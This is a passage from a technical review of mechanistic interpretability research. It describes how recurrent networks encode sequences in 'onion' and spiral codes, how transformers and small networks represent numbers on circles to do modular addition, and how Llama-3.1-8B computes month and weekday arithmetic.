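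To replace a symbol in a trained network, they added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled according to position. In the network with 64 numbers, this worked 87 per cent of the time, but only 21 per cent when they removed the exponential decay from the scaling. Success in reading the state also depended heavily on the probe. A linear probe recovered 1 per cent of whole sequences, and a non-linear probe that predicted all the symbols at once recovered 4 per cent. A probe that identified and subtracted one symbol at a time recovered 97 per cent.

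In the onion, each symbol contributes its own vector. The length of that vector gives the symbol's position, whereas the length of the whole state does not, which distinguishes the onion from the puzzle's disc. The vectors still add, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, but a longer vector means an earlier symbol rather than a more intense one, which breaks Olah's scaling condition.

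Csordás and colleagues attribute the code to a lack of space for separate directions. Giving each of the 30 symbols its own direction at each of nine positions would take 270 directions, while the onion needs only 30. Their own control experiment weakens this explanation for networks with 64 numbers, because networks of that size solved the task perfectly with linear codes when trained without their output fed back in. The networks without feedback struggled only at 48 numbers. So the onion was not strictly necessary at 64 numbers, but feedback made it usable and the networks learned it.

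The bottom row of the table should also be read with caution, because onion edits worked on large networks that do have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates in those networks also close in sequence, so a gradual decay can approximate them. The evidence for the onion code in the small networks is that onion edits worked and linear edits failed, and both results are needed. The code is also limited to returning symbols in order or in reverse order. It is less useful to transformers, which can look back at earlier positions directly, and the researchers did not test whether transformers use it.

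### From onion to spiral

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for an onion representation in a network that repeats English words. They trained an LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, on the 30,000 most common words as sequences of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. They then measured the change in the network's state as it read each phoneme. The changes were smaller later in the word, as in an onion, but their direction also depended on position. The same phoneme produced changes in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones.

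They therefore added a rotation to the formula. As the position advances, the phoneme's vector shrinks, and each pair of its coordinates also turns by a fixed angle per step, with a different angle for each pair. The vector traces a spiral. To compare the formulas, the researchers edited one phoneme in the state, for instance changing "ant" to "ast", and checked whether the network produced exactly the new sequence:

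| Edit | Separate subspaces (best version) | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to invented word | 17.3% | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Invented word to real word | 22.7% | 90.1% | 92.7% |

The spiral's advantage came mostly from the fourth position onward, where the lengths are so small that they are hard to distinguish. The spiral formula has fewer adjustable numbers than the onion formula, so extra flexibility does not explain its advantage. However, adding the same rotation to the original onion formula, which has a linear term as well as the decay, lowered its accuracy from 65 to 62 per cent. The benefit of rotation therefore depends on the rest of the formula. The comparison also covers only one trained network. Many of the failed edits would have produced sound sequences that English doesn't use. When the researchers excluded words with three-phoneme sequences absent from the training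 words, the spiral's accuracy on invented words rose from 72 to 87 per cent.

Momeni and colleagues also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. The response changed less from one phoneme to the next later in the word, even when they compared phonemes of similar predictability. They had too few repetitions of the same phoneme at different positions to test for rotation in the brain.

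### What normalisation does to length

Normalisation layers in transformers can remove information held in an activation's length. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) breaks LayerNorm, the most familiar type, into steps. LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, which brings every vector to a length of about √N in N dimensions, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. RMSNorm, a simpler version, skips the subtraction. In both cases, doubling an activation also doubles the divisor, so h and 2h produce almost identical outputs. A layer that reads normalised activations therefore cannot use a radial code based on the vector's total length.

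Normalisation can preserve differences in radius within a small subspace. Suppose countries lie at radius 1 in some plane and everything else lies at radius 3, while the other dimensions contribute a length of 10. Dividing by the total length turns the radii into 0.10 and 0.29, so they still differ almost threefold. The layers of the onion also keep their order, because normalisation shrinks them all by the same factor. Csordás and colleagues even included a LayerNorm in their peeling probe because it made training faster. Subtracting a symbol from a normalised state would be harder, since the right amount to subtract would depend on the rest of the sequence.

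Whether length can carry information also depends on where the network normalises. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the common Pre-LN design, in which each layer reads a normalised copy of the activation but adds its output to an unnormalised running total, whose length can keep growing. Later layers cannot read this length directly, but it affects how much their additions change the total's direction. An addition of length 5 at right angles turns a vector of length 10 by 27 degrees, but a vector of length 20 by only 14. Zhang and colleagues propose designs in which each layer rotates the running total without changing its length, so length cannot carry information.

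In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) measured how much the length of activations matters in Pythia-410M, a language model with LayerNorm. They moved activations in eight middle layers by the same distance, either by rotating them or by rescaling them to be longer or shorter. Typical activations were 15 to 25 long. At a distance of 1, rotation increased the model's loss by 0.368 and rescaling by only 0.009. At a distance of 5, however, rescaling reduced accuracy on a test of subject–verb agreement from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent, while rotation reduced it only to 87.9 per cent.

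They conclude that length has a special role in syntax, but the agreement result is hard to interpret. The same rotation severely damaged the model, raising its loss on ordinary text from 4.1 to 7.9, but the model still chose the right verb almost as often as before. The test also used only 200 sentence pairs. Vardhan and Teja found a different pattern in models with RMSNorm and suggest that the effect depends on the architecture. RMSNorm's lack of mean subtraction is unlikely to be the reason, because *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that the coordinates of models' activations already average close to zero. Other differences between the model families could explain the contrast.

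## Modular addition in small networks

Small networks trained on modular addition also arrange numbers in circles, although their training data contains no text. Given two numbers a and b, the network must output c, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, 9 + 5 gives 2, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime p and present each number from 0 to p − 1 as a separate token, so the input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3.

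Word co-occurrence can produce a weekday circle but not the circles found in modular addition. In the complete table of sums, every a appears once with every b and once with every c. All pairs therefore co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and the matrix M from the word-embedding theory would be zero everywhere. Only the triple (a, b, c) carries information, so the circles must come from the task.

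### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The transformer places every number on several circles, each with its own frequency k. On a given circle, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Frequency 1 puts the numbers in counting order, while frequency 14 puts 8 and 105 on either side of 0. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers share a position on any circle.

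The network first looks up the coordinates of a and b. It then combines them with the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the position of a + b on the circle. If the sum exceeds p, the angle simply goes past a full turn, which takes care of the remainder. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c:

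cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a fixed c, this is a weighted sum of the two values from the previous step, so a linear output layer can compute it. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The network adds the scores from its frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each step is 51.4 degrees, so 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

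cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
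| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its nearest rivals. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap to 1.60. Some of that increase comes from adding two scores together, but the average gap per frequency also rises from 0.38 to 0.80, because 1 and 3 are next to 2 on the first circle but 103 degrees away from it on the second. Adding frequency 3 as well would give the right answer a score of 3 and every other candidate a score of −0.5.

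Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. Modulo 113, every circle places a wrong answer only 3.2 degrees from the right one, which leaves a gap of 0.0015. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their network, weighted equally, the gap would be about 2.4.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They then used a Fourier transform to split each coordinate of the embeddings into waves over the numbers 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights leading from the hidden layer to the scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies. These weights gave ten directions in the hidden layer, one for the sine and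 one for the cosine at each frequency w. The algorithm requires the activity along each direction to follow either cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), and these functions accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation along each one.

To test whether the network depends on its periodic weights, the researchers removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the already tiny loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Together, these tests are much stronger evidence than a plot of a circle, because they check every step from input to output.

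Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could also follow it during training. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it could answer the others. This delayed generalisation, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues used two measures to see what happened during the delay. Restricted loss measures how well the network does when only the key frequencies are kept in its scores. Excluded loss measures how well it does on its training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

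For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising answers without using the circles. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the network increasingly relied on the circles, although its test loss had not improved. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, long after the circles had formed, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

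These measures require the final frequencies, so they could not have predicted when the network would generalise. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. They also describe a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which memorising and generalising circuits compete under weight decay because they differ in efficiency. This theory correctly predicted that some networks would generalise only partly and that others would generalise and then lose the ability.

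### The same circles with a different algorithm

Networks with circular embeddings can use them to add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value. Both kinds could develop circles. The ordinary transformer used the algorithm above, called the clock, which needs to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this multiplication. With constant attention, the network can only add the two embeddings before its hidden layer, and it learned another method, called the pizza.

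The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to identify the line, but the first factor can be negative, so a midpoint may lie on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve this problem, and ReLU units can compute them easily. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, combining absolute values also doubles the angle, from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b). The score for c is then approximately

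|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. If they are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the score is weak. Modulo 7, the pairs 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. At frequency 1, the factor is 0.90 for the first pair but 0.22 for the second, which reduces the correct answer's lead over the next-highest answer from the clock's 0.38 to 0.08. At frequency 2, 6 and 3 are only 51 degrees apart, and using both circles raises the lead to 0.76. A clock uses extra frequencies to separate the candidate answers, while a pizza also needs them to handle pairs on which one circle fails.

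To test this account, Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the embeddings of a network with constant attention. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. With one circle, the network was only 33 per cent accurate, and its errors were concentrated at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. They also varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks switched from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths.

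Many networks used neither algorithm. Circular embeddings are useful for modular addition, but only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for them. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### Why waves give the largest margin

Gromov reduced the problem to a two-layer network without attention in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). The network's hidden units square their input, which gives the products the task needs, because (cos wa + cos wb)² contains 2 cos wa cos wb. Gromov wrote down periodic weights that solve the task and found that training arrives at approximately the same weights, with or without regularisation. Nanda and colleagues' transformer needed some form of regularisation to generalise, so the need for regularisation depends on the network. *Grokking Modular Polynomials*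 (2024) found similar periodic weights in networks that add four numbers. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a model trained on a more complex arithmetic task and found a neuron that closely matches Gromov's formula.

An explicit solution shows that waves work, but a network of this kind can also memorise the table. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that waves achieve the largest possible margin. The margin is the smallest difference, over all pairs (a, b), between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score, for a fixed total size of the weights. As regularisation becomes very weak, the margin of the network with the lowest regularised loss approaches this maximum.

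Their theorem applies to a network trained on the whole table, with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units. At the maximum margin, the weights for a, b and c within each active unit are cosine waves of the same frequency. Each frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit.

The reason that each unit has a single frequency comes from its contribution to the average margin:

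2 / ((p − 1)p²) × Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

Here u, v and w are the unit's weights for a, b and c, the hats denote their Fourier components, and the sum runs over all frequencies j except zero. Each term multiplies three components, but the limit on weight size applies to the sum of their squares. If a unit splits its weight equally between two frequencies, each component shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2. The two products add up to 71 per cent of the product from a single frequency, so it is better for the unit to use just one.

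In the theorem, weight size is the sum of the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors, rather than the usual sum of squares. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the natural measure for squared activations, as the sum of squares is for ReLU. In experiments with the cubic penalty, almost all the strength of each squaring unit was at one frequency. ReLU units trained with the ordinary penalty had about 90 per cent of their strength at one frequency, so the pattern also appears outside the theorem's conditions, though less purely.

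The requirement to use every frequency does not carry over to Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used five out of 56. The theorem also describes the best possible weights but does not show that gradient descent will find them. Explaining how they emerge requires studying how the network trains.

### How training selects frequencies

All frequencies are equivalent in the task itself. Multiplying every number by 14 modulo 113 keeps all the sums correct but turns the frequency-14 circle into the frequency-1 circle. Something other than the task must therefore determine which frequencies a network learns, and the input encoding is one possibility. Kunin and colleagues studied this in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), using a two-layer network with squared activations and very small starting weights. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of one pattern. The network learned the frequencies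 in that pattern one at a time, from strongest to weakest. At each stage, a different group of units learned one frequency and reduced the error as far as it could. The estimated minimum wait for a new frequency grows with the inverse cube of its strength, so weak ones can take far longer to appear.

With the usual encoding, which gives each number its own separate input, all frequencies are equally strong and this rule provides no order. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, showed that the random starting weights then decide. Each unit starts with a mixture of all frequencies. Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in the unit's input and output weights. Squaring a wave with phase φ produces a wave with phase 2φ, so the output wave should have phase 2φ too. If D is the difference between 2φ and the actual output phase, then early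 in training

rate of change of α ≈ 2pαβ cos D

rate of change of β ≈ pα² cos D

Training also drives D towards zero. A frequency grows faster when it is better aligned and aligns faster when it is stronger. The frequencies do not interfere with one another at this stage, so a small initial advantage in strength or alignment grows until one frequency dominates the unit, a process that He and colleagues compare to a lottery. Their proof assumes squared activations, small starting weights and training on the full table. In experiments modulo 23 with 512 ReLU units, each unit also settled on one frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared.

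These networks use the same input weights for a and b, which introduces a squared version of the pizza factor. He et al. calculated the scores when all frequencies are present and the units' phases are evenly spread. The unwanted terms mostly cancel, but smaller peaks remain at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer, 2, scores 2.5 units, while the false peaks at 3 (2a) and 1 (2b) score 0.75 and everything else scores −1. The network still answers correctly because the false peaks are lower. The best network in the theorem of Morwani et al. has separate weights for a and b and gives every pair the same margin.

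He and colleagues also replaced ReLU in the trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with |x| or x² but fell to about 4 per cent, roughly chance, with x or x³. Only the part of the activation that treats x and −x alike seems to matter, which explains why results for squared activations are so informative about ReLU networks on this task.

Their account of grokking differs somewhat from the earlier one. In a run trained on 75 per cent of the table, Fourier components were already growing in the units while the network was memorising, but each unit still had a mix of frequencies. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each unit. The total size of the weights kept growing during the first stage of generalisation, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer it fell while the circles formed. The two networks had different architectures and training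 settings, so the sequence may not be universal.

Units can also fail to specialise in a single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, considered a network with one ReLU unit. From some starting weights, the unit is active for only one pair of numbers, and training soon switches it off permanently, leaving weights that contain every frequency in equal amounts. In a second case, the unit remains active but memorises a single entry of the table. Both outcomes have a positive probability under random initialisation, so gradient descent does not always make a unit specialise in one frequency. This does not contradict the results for wide networks, because one unit cannot learn the whole task.

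*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the earlier theories. They analyse the weights as waves from the outset, which shows how waves compete but not why the training data should lead to waves at all. The paper instead starts from statistics of the training examples, identifies which ones dominate the early gradients, and derives the Fourier patterns from them. It applies this method to a two-layer network trained on a table with some incorrect labels. The derivation of the month circle from word counts also starts with the data, but here the relevant statistics have to involve the answer as well as the two inputs.

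## Whether language models calculate with the weekday and month circles

Small networks trained on modular addition calculate by adding angles on their circles. Language models also have circles for weekdays and months, and a question such as "what month is six months after August?" is addition modulo 12. A model could answer by going halfway round the month circle, but word co-occurrence can produce that circle even in a model that never calculates with it. Two teams have tested for this calculation by changing a model's activations while it answers such questions, and they reached different conclusions about what the circle does.

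### Moving the starting day

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", each after a short introductory sentence. They asked 49 weekday questions (seven days with seven offsets each) and 144 month questions (twelve months with twelve offsets each). They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right day or month above every other day or month.

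| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has clear weekday and month circles but did no better than guessing, so having a circle does not enable a model to calculate with it. The two larger models failed when the same kind of problem was written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were one day too early. Mistral also missed all seven questions with an offset of seven days, which is a full turn of the weekday circle and leads back to the starting day.

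To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circle, the researchers edited the activation at the word for the starting day. They reduced the activations to their top five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with the days or months evenly spaced in calendar order. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they put Thursday's ideal point into the fitted plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. The averaging removed any other copies of "Monday" that the model might have used instead. The edit needed only the label "Thursday", not an activation from a prompt about Thursday.

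They made 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months at each layer. For comparison, they also tried replacing the whole activation with one from a real Thursday prompt, replacing only its top five components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In the early layers, the circle edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with a real one, especially for weekdays, and usually better than replacing five components. But the comparison with five components favours the circle, because the five-component edit left the rest of the original day's activation in place. All the edits lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

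At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle edit raised the new answer's score to 2.58 above the original answer's. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so this typically made the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original. The researchers repeated the test with the weekday plane that their sparse autoencoder had found without labels, and the gap was 2.01, which corresponds to about 7 times the probability. At layer 6, this plane also worked, with a gap of 2.32, but the plane fitted with labels at layer 8 had no useful effect. The result therefore does not depend on using a supervised probe to search for a circle. When the researchers tried points across the plane, at 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

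Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but they were more cautious about which algorithm the models use. At the final token, where the model produces its answer, the top principal components showed no obvious circle. After they subtracted everything that depended on the starting day alone or the offset alone, the answers formed a very clear circle at layer 25 of Mistral. They suggested that the models may be using something like the clock or pizza algorithm in their late layers.

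The edits show that the models read the starting day from this plane, but not how they then compute the answer. If a later layer converted Wednesday's position into the number 3, moving the point would change the answer in the same way.

### Circles for ordinary numbers

Language models do represent numbers on circles, but the periods of these circles come from decimal notation. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers of up to 260, and it reached 99.7 per cent accuracy. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which transforms the activation at each token separately. The researchers calculated how much each part raised or lowered the score of every possible answer from 0 to 520, then split these scores into waves. Besides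 slow waves, they found strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, for example, the MLP in layer 33 gave even numbers higher scores. The paper calls these periodic components Fourier features.

The slow waves give the rough size of the answer and the fast ones pick out the exact number. To show this, Zhou and colleagues removed either all waves with periods longer than about 10 or all the shorter ones. These are the accuracies that remained:

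| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually ended in the right digit. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

The fast waves came from the model's pre-training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, the waves did not appear and accuracy reached only 94.4 per cent. A smaller GPT-2 reached 54 per cent accuracy when trained from scratch, and 100 per cent in all five runs when it started with number embeddings from a pre-trained model. Training on ordinary addition, which never wraps round, did not lead these networks to form circles the way training on modular addition does.

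Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at three models that had no fine-tuning on addition: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activation for a number a, apart from a constant, as

h(a) ≈ va + Σ [c cos(2πa/T) + s sin(2πa/T)]

where the sum runs over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, and v and each period's c and s are vectors fitted to the activations. The first term is a straight line and the others are circles. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, so they call the full shape a generalised helix. The circle of period 2 contains only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

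To test the formula, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the formula's approximation of the right number's activation. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. The circles without the line gave 6.83, the top nine principal components 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms 3.09. Addition therefore depends mostly on the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so the formula cannot fit just any arrangement of the numbers. The formula was less complete for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, where the principal components did better.

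GPT-J appears to add numbers using a version of the clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B than it did for the other models. They also mention Nikankin and colleagues' rival account, in which models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb built into individual neurons.

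Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, also found decimal circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues' two main models, with a separate circle for each digit of a number. Moving a digit halfway round its circle, which adds 5 modulo 10, often changed the number as intended.

The names of months and days share part of this number code. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models that turn a word into the next one in its sequence, such as Monday into Tuesday or "one" into "two". The team trained a probe on Pythia-1.4B to read the last digit of numerals. When they applied it to words and letters from other sequences, it gave the right position modulo 10 in 94 of 102 cases. One direction, for example, was active for "2", "32", "second", "twelve" and "February".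 Editing these directions could also change which word came next. For months, this worked in 53 per cent of cases when the new digit was larger than the old one, and much less often when it was smaller. So some language models could already represent August as 8, but nobody had shown that they used this to answer calendar questions.

### August plus six is fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does use it. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and compared these questions with ordinary sums such as "6+8=".

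The errors gave a first hint that the model does not calculate by rotating around a circle, since rotation would make the end of the year no harder to cross than any other point. The model was always right when the answer fell in the same year as the starting month, but its accuracy dropped to 55 per cent when the count ran past December. Accuracy also fell from 95 to 65 per cent for weekdays and from 100 to 61 per cent for hours. This hint is weak, however, because Llama 3 8B made only one error on Engels and colleagues' 144 month questions, 78 of which run past December. The two studies used different prompts, scoring rules and versions of Llama.

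To trace the computation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for small subspaces that each hold one piece of information. For the starting month, the method looks for a subspace whose contents can be replaced with those from another prompt to change only the starting month. Replacing the contents in "two months after April" with those from "six months after October" should make the model answer December, two months after October. The researchers looked for similar subspaces for the offset and the answer, then tested the subspaces on pairs of prompts held out of training.

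For "six months after August", the offset, six, reaches the final token at layer 15, and August reaches it by layer 18. Just before layer 18's MLP, August and six are in separate eight-dimensional subspaces, and swapping in a different month or offset gave the predicted result in 93 and 98 per cent of tests respectively. After the MLP, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, while swapping the answer worked 85 per cent of the time. The model therefore combines the two inputs mostly in this MLP. The same happened at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

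Next, the researchers copied the contents of these subspaces from one kind of question to another. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the second month, because 14 is 2 more than 12. At layer 18, these transfers worked about as often as the model answered equivalent month questions correctly on its own. They worked at least 40 per cent of the time for each of the three kinds of calendar question.

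The reverse transfer is stronger evidence. Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model output 14. Over all the month questions, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and the transfer never made a month name more likely. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced 9 and 21 respectively, although the answer to both is September. Those two sums are the same point on a circle of twelve months, so the model must hold something other than a point on that circle at this stage. Even when the model got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October" (a sum of 30), the transfer revealed the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. Many of its mistakes therefore come from converting the sum to a month after adding correctly.

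### Small circles in the middle of the calculation

The sum has its own set of circles. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum at every period up to 150. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out. At layer 18, the same probes also found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. On each circle, the model has to solve only a small problem in modular addition:

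| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

As in the small networks, the extra circles separate neighbouring answers. On a circle of period 100, 14 is 3.6 degrees from 13 and 15, but on the circle of period 2 it is opposite both. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This would explain why some transfers produced a sum that was 100 too high. For ordinary addition, the model must use other information to distinguish the two numbers.

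To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers changed the sum represented on all the relevant circles at once. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so setting each circle to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the model's answers followed the new sum, although the probes were trained only on ordinary addition. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied by prompt. Changing the sum largely failed for "three months after January" but worked well for "seven months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

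A small group of neurons does much of the addition. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP whose output pointed most strongly into the subspace that holds the answer to ordinary sums. That is 0.2 per cent of the neurons in this MLP. They then switched off either these 28 or all the others in the same MLP. For offsets of up to one cycle, the accuracies were:

| Task | Unchanged | Others off | The 28 off | Chance |
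|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The neurons form groups by period. Those that respond to every fifth sum, for example, write to the circle of period 5, and together their outputs point to the position of the sum on it. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the activation h, so its output is

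SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

where g and u are the directions it reads, d is the direction it writes, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting month, day or hour and the other mainly on the offset. In one of them, the first reading is high when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The clock algorithm needs products of this kind, one factor from each input. For ordinary sums, however, both readings in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers.

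Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just these two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected if the circle of period 2 separates adjacent sums.

Weekdays fit this account less well than months and hours. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into ordinary addition, the output was consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. When they steered with the circles, the best results came from numbering Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They have no good explanation for how the model numbers the days. The weekday questions also rely mainly on the periods 2, 5 and 10, which cannot distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 12. With Monday as 1, those sums mean Tuesday and Friday, so the model must have some other way to tell them apart. The 28 neurons clearly matter for weekday questions, but the evidence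 that the model answers them by adding ordinary numbers is weaker.

### A circle at each end

Most of the two teams' results are compatible, because the teams edited the computation at different points. Engels and colleagues changed the starting month or day at its own token, mainly in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues changed the result at the final token in layer 18. If the model reads August from the month circle, converts it to 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February, both kinds of edit should work.

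Feucht and colleagues found circles that support this sequence. Using Engels and colleagues' fitting method, they recovered a circle for the starting month or day at that word's token in every layer they tried. At the final token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already available after layer 18. Engels and colleagues had found their circle of answers in Mistral at roughly the same depth. Since the answer circle appears after the addition, the addition cannot have happened there.

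The failure to find a circle at layer 18 is weaker evidence than the transfers between tasks. The method searches only the top five principal components, and in Mistral the circle of answers did not appear in the top components until Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the two inputs. The month circle might have been present at layer 18 but hidden in the same way. The transfers avoid this problem because they show directly that the model represented a sum of 21, whereas a month circle would represent only September.

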